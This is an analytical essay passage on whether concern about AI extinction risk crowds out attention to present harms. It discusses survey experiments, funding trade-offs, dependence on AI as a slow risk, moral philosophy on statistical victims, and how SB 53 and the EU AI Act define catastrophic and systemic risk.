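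The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Belief that AI could cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold three or four of those would appear true by chance. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

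One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction. In the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants and was partly meant to check such findings, the rating rose by 0.11 points. The published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely, but a very small one remains possible.

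*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study as evidence that concern about one danger tends to strengthen concern about others. The first experiment fits that claim, but the third gives it little support. The safer conclusion is that reading a few headlines about extinction does not make people noticeably less worried about bias or lost jobs. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi says the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

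However, the critics mostly worry about institutions. A person can be very concerned about several dangers at once, but money a foundation spends on one is not available for another. Suppose funders spend $100 million a year on present harms. Concern about extinction then brings in $60 million of new money, but also leads the funders to move $10 million out of their existing programmes. Total spending would rise by 60 percent while funding for people harmed now fell by a tenth, and an opinion survey would detect neither change.

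Hoes and Gilardi did not study budgets, legislation or research careers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, lists funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the questions they left open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible. To settle whether distant risks draw attention and resources away from present harms, researchers would have to track grants and parliamentary time over several years, and ask young scientists what they would otherwise have studied.

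Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that governments paid less attention to existential risk at their 2025 summit in Paris than in the two previous years. It supports the shift for now, and recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on urgent risks as long as they understand the existential one.

Campaigners who care only about extinction may also have reason to talk about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

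### A danger that belongs to both camps

Dependence on AI is hard to place in this dispute because its early effects are present harms. The students who did worse in their exam in Bastani and colleagues' trial had already been harmed. If AI made the Polish doctors less attentive, some of their patients went home with growths that a doctor should have found.

Some people regard dependence on AI as a danger to civilisation. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a map of arguments about AI risk, includes the argument that people will gradually forget how to maintain civilisation and be unable to relearn it. Evan Liu (2026), in *AI's Catastrophic Risk Isn't Rogue Machines, It's Cognitive Surrender*, describes classmates at Harvard who finish projects with a few prompts and see little point in mastering anything. His evidence concerns students' motivation today, and he doesn't explain how losing it would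 lead to catastrophe. People who focus on present harms could make the same complaint as those who focus on distant risks.

Kasirzadeh offers a way to reconcile the two. If existential catastrophe can result from accumulated smaller harms, people who address those harms are also addressing its first stages. She calls the usual separation between social and existential risks "epistemically unsound", and wants safety researchers to give as much attention to how social harms combine as to how a superintelligence might fail. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, had already looked for ways existing systems could worsen dangers such as nuclear war. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise argue that addressing current problems could help prevent extinction.

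Attention to distant risks can avoid coming at the expense of present harms when one measure addresses both. For example, a chatbot that gives hints instead of answers helps this year's students, and may also mean that more people are able to check AI's work in thirty years.

It works less well for harms that don't accumulate. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter, and held him for about 30 hours. This was a serious injustice, but it did little to make civilisation more fragile. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk has existential implications. If funders ranked present harms only by how much they contribute to a future collapse, wrongful arrests like Williams's would come near the bottom, and the critics' complaint would be justified.

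### Spending ten million pounds

Even where the two concerns overlap, they can compete for money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a health service has £10 million to spend and has found that its software for checking photographs of moles often misses cancer on dark skin. It could recall the 20,000 dark-skinned patients whom the software has cleared, which would save 40 lives. It could instead pay for a reserve of doctors who practise without AI, which would save 2,000 lives if a long outage came within ten years.

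Or it could pay dermatologists to judge each new photograph before they see the software's answer. Over ten years, this would save 25 lives by catching mistakes, and it would also keep dermatologists skilled enough to save 1,000 lives in a long outage. The best choice depends on how likely such an outage is.

| Chance of a long outage | Lives saved by calling patients back | By keeping a reserve | By judging photographs first |
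|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 40 | 20 | 35 |
| 2 percent | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| 3 percent | 40 | 60 | 55 |

Judging photographs first saves the most lives if the chance is between 1.5 and 2.5 percent. It is never the worst choice in the table, so it is attractive to a health service that can't estimate the chance. But it does nothing for the patients the software has already cleared, 40 of whom will die if nobody calls them back.

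### Known victims and statistical ones

The table gives every expected death the same weight. Many people think that someone we know to be in danger has a stronger claim to help than a statistical victim, someone who will suffer but whom nobody can yet identify. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the public would send money for a six-year-old girl who needed an operation, but would hardly react to news that underfunded hospitals would cause slightly more deaths.

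This could be a failure of imagination, but there is also an argument for it. Some philosophers think we should compare people's claims one at a time instead of adding them up. The health service knows who the 20,000 patients are, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of dying if it doesn't call them back. If it serves 20 million people and the chance of an outage is 3 percent, the reserve would reduce each person's risk of death by only about 1 in 330,000. Each of the cleared patients therefore has far more at stake than any member of the public, although the reserve would save more lives on average.

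The usual reply is that statistical victims are real people who will die just as surely as identified ones, even though nobody knows yet who they will be. That is true of road deaths, which happen every year, but less clearly true of a rare catastrophe, because there is a 97 percent chance that the outage never happens and the reserve saves nobody.

A better reply is that everyone would have agreed in advance to the policy that saves the most lives, since anyone might have ended up in either group. This holds only if people share the risks fairly equally. Patients with dark skin could not have expected an equal share, because the software fails mostly on them. The case for comparing totals is therefore weakest when the same people keep suffering the present harms, as they often do with discrimination.

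The health service also has a particular duty to these patients because it chose the software. It would owe them something even if strangers needed the money more.

These are good reasons to give present victims extra weight, but not unlimited weight. A government that always put known victims first would never pay for vaccines or flood defences, because somebody is always ill today. If the health service counted each cleared patient's life double, calling those patients back would count as saving 80 lives, more than the reserve would save on average at a 3 percent chance of an outage. At 5 percent, the reserve would save 100 lives on average and be the better choice even with the double weighting.

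Totals can also hide grave harm to one person behind small benefits to many. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, in great pain, during a World Cup match. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Most people think the station must rescue him, however many millions are watching, even though a large enough audience would make the total disappointment greater than his pain. In 2014, Alex Voorhoeve proposed that smaller claims should count only if they are serious enough compared with the largest one. On this view, a million headaches could never outweigh a death, but many people each losing a leg might.

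On this view, saving every other patient ten minutes would not justify a hospital's use of software that misses cancers. But the view does not put present victims ahead of people who would die in a future catastrophe, because those deaths would be as grave as deaths today. It matters more for a slow decline in knowledge, which might harm millions of people only slightly each.

### Harms too small to notice

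Ignoring small losses is dangerous, though, when many of them fall on the same people. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim wired to a machine. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference made by any single turn, but by the end the pain is severe. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

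Parfit thought the torturers still act wrongly, because each act belongs to a set of acts that together cause great harm. Reliance on AI can cause harm in a similar way. Hardly anyone is worse off when one programmer asks a chatbot instead of a public forum, but when hundreds of thousands do, a beginner may find no recent answers.

The programmer is much less to blame than a torturer. She wants to fix her code, she harms nobody on purpose, and she never owed the public an answer. She and the people who lose by her silence may also benefit from the same technology. Parfit's example still shows that the combined harm can be severe even when each person's contribution makes no difference, but it doesn't show that using a chatbot is wrong.

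Sometimes the contribution does matter, if only by chance. Suppose a forum helps 50,000 people and will close once 1,000 of its regular contributors have left. A contributor who doesn't know how many have left has about a one in 1,000 chance of being the person whose departure closes it, so on average her leaving deprives 50 people of the forum's help. If she can see that the forum is thriving, the chance is close to zero and she has little reason to stay on this account.

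Appeals to individual conscience are a poor remedy, because a doctor who practises without AI works longer days but makes no noticeable difference to her country's resilience. A rule that all doctors should do some of their work without AI shares the extra work among them and makes a worthwhile difference to resilience. But governments make such rules only for problems they have noticed, and they can easily miss a harm that grows in unnoticeable steps.

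### Why slow dangers get little attention

Kuhlemann (2019), in *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, argues that some dangers attract money and publicity for reasons that have little to do with their size. In Cooke's summary of her argument, the "sexy" risks fit neatly into one academic subject, arrive suddenly and involve impressive technology. Astronomers study asteroids, for example, and a rocket might deflect one. "Unsexy" risks involve many subjects, build up gradually and result mainly from how people behave. As these risks grow, people adjust their idea of what is normal.

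Dependence on AI has nearly all the features of an unsexy risk. Its effects are spread across teaching, medicine, software and publishing, so no single profession is responsible for it. A trainee who joins a department where nobody reads scans without AI will think this is normal. The exception is that dependence involves a famous technology, but this may not bring it more attention, because people find stories about machines rebelling more interesting than stories about doctors becoming less careful.

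But a danger isn't serious just because people overlook it. Kuhlemann's main example is overpopulation, and birth rates in more than half of the world's countries have now fallen below the level that keeps a population stable. Her account helps explain why dependence on AI might receive too little attention, but it doesn't show that dependence deserves more.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, trace the neglect to the way researchers define their subject. Most have looked for hazards, such as a supervolcano or a misaligned superintelligence, that could destroy humanity directly. Students of ordinary disasters treat risk as a product:

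risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

An earthquake is a hazard, badly built houses are a vulnerability, and living in an earthquake zone is exposure. Cooke warns against putting numbers into the formula, which is mainly a reminder that a disaster has several causes. In a cyberattack on hospital software, the attack is the hazard, the staff's inability to work without the software is the vulnerability, and the number of hospitals that use it determines the exposure. A list of hazards would include the attack but not the staff's lost skill.

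Liu, Lauta and Maas also distinguish between vulnerabilities that result from a failure to act and those that people create through carelessness. Their examples of the second kind include the world's reliance on a few staple crops, which lets one plant disease threaten harvests everywhere. Ten hospitals that replace their own reviewers with the same AI system create a similar weakness.

Reducing a vulnerability helps against several hazards at once. Doctors who can work without AI are useful after a cyberattack, a war or the bankruptcy of an AI company, so nobody has to predict which will happen. Simple technical solutions can create false confidence. A government that has paid for backup servers may think it has solved the problem, even though no one in its hospitals could manage if the backup failed too.

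Liu, Lauta and Maas think slow and indirect routes to disaster may be more likely than sudden ones, but they give no estimate. The history they rely on supports only half of their argument, because past civilisations often declined slowly but other people usually rebuilt.

### What the law counts as a catastrophe

Lawmakers can exclude slow dangers by how they define a catastrophe. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety information about them. The largest developers must also explain how they manage "catastrophic risk" and regularly send the state a summary of such risks from their internal use of the models.

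The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a guide to the law, lists the number of victims and the three kinds of conduct as alternatives, but the enacted text requires both harm on that scale and one of the three kinds of conduct.

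Suppose doctors across California trust a model so completely that they stop noticing its mistakes, and 5,000 patients die over ten years as a result. This would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the deaths would not come from a single incident. If the model instead stopped working one night and 200 patients died before morning, that would be a single incident, but it still would not count because the model would have done none of the three things the law lists. Deleting the words "single incident" would therefore not be enough to make the law cover dependence.

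There are sensible reasons for such a narrow definition. Developers have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, a deadline that only works for events with a date. A company in San Francisco also can't measure whether doctors in Fresno are losing their skills. But a developer could comply fully with the law without ever considering dependence.

The European Union's AI Act is much broader. According to *Systemic Risk (AI Definition)*, a short explanation of the term, a "systemic risk" comes from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It has a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it can spread widely through products built on the models. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come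 from a single incident. A recital of the Act gives discrimination, disinformation and threats to democratic values as examples, along with models that copy themselves, so present and future dangers appear in the same list.

The 5,000 Californian deaths could plausibly count as a systemic risk in Europe if the doctors had relied on a general-purpose model. The Polish endoscopists' system would not qualify, because it does only one job. Even a broad definition doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice must always examine four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They have to identify any others themselves, and a company has little reason to look for evidence that customers rely on its product too much.

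Medical boards, school inspectors and aviation authorities are better placed to look for dependence on AI, since they can test people's unaided skill and already have power over training. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of such bodies that share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for weaknesses that build up across many banks. SB 53 would not prevent this, because it overrides local rules only where they concern how developers manage catastrophic risk, and its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover dependence.
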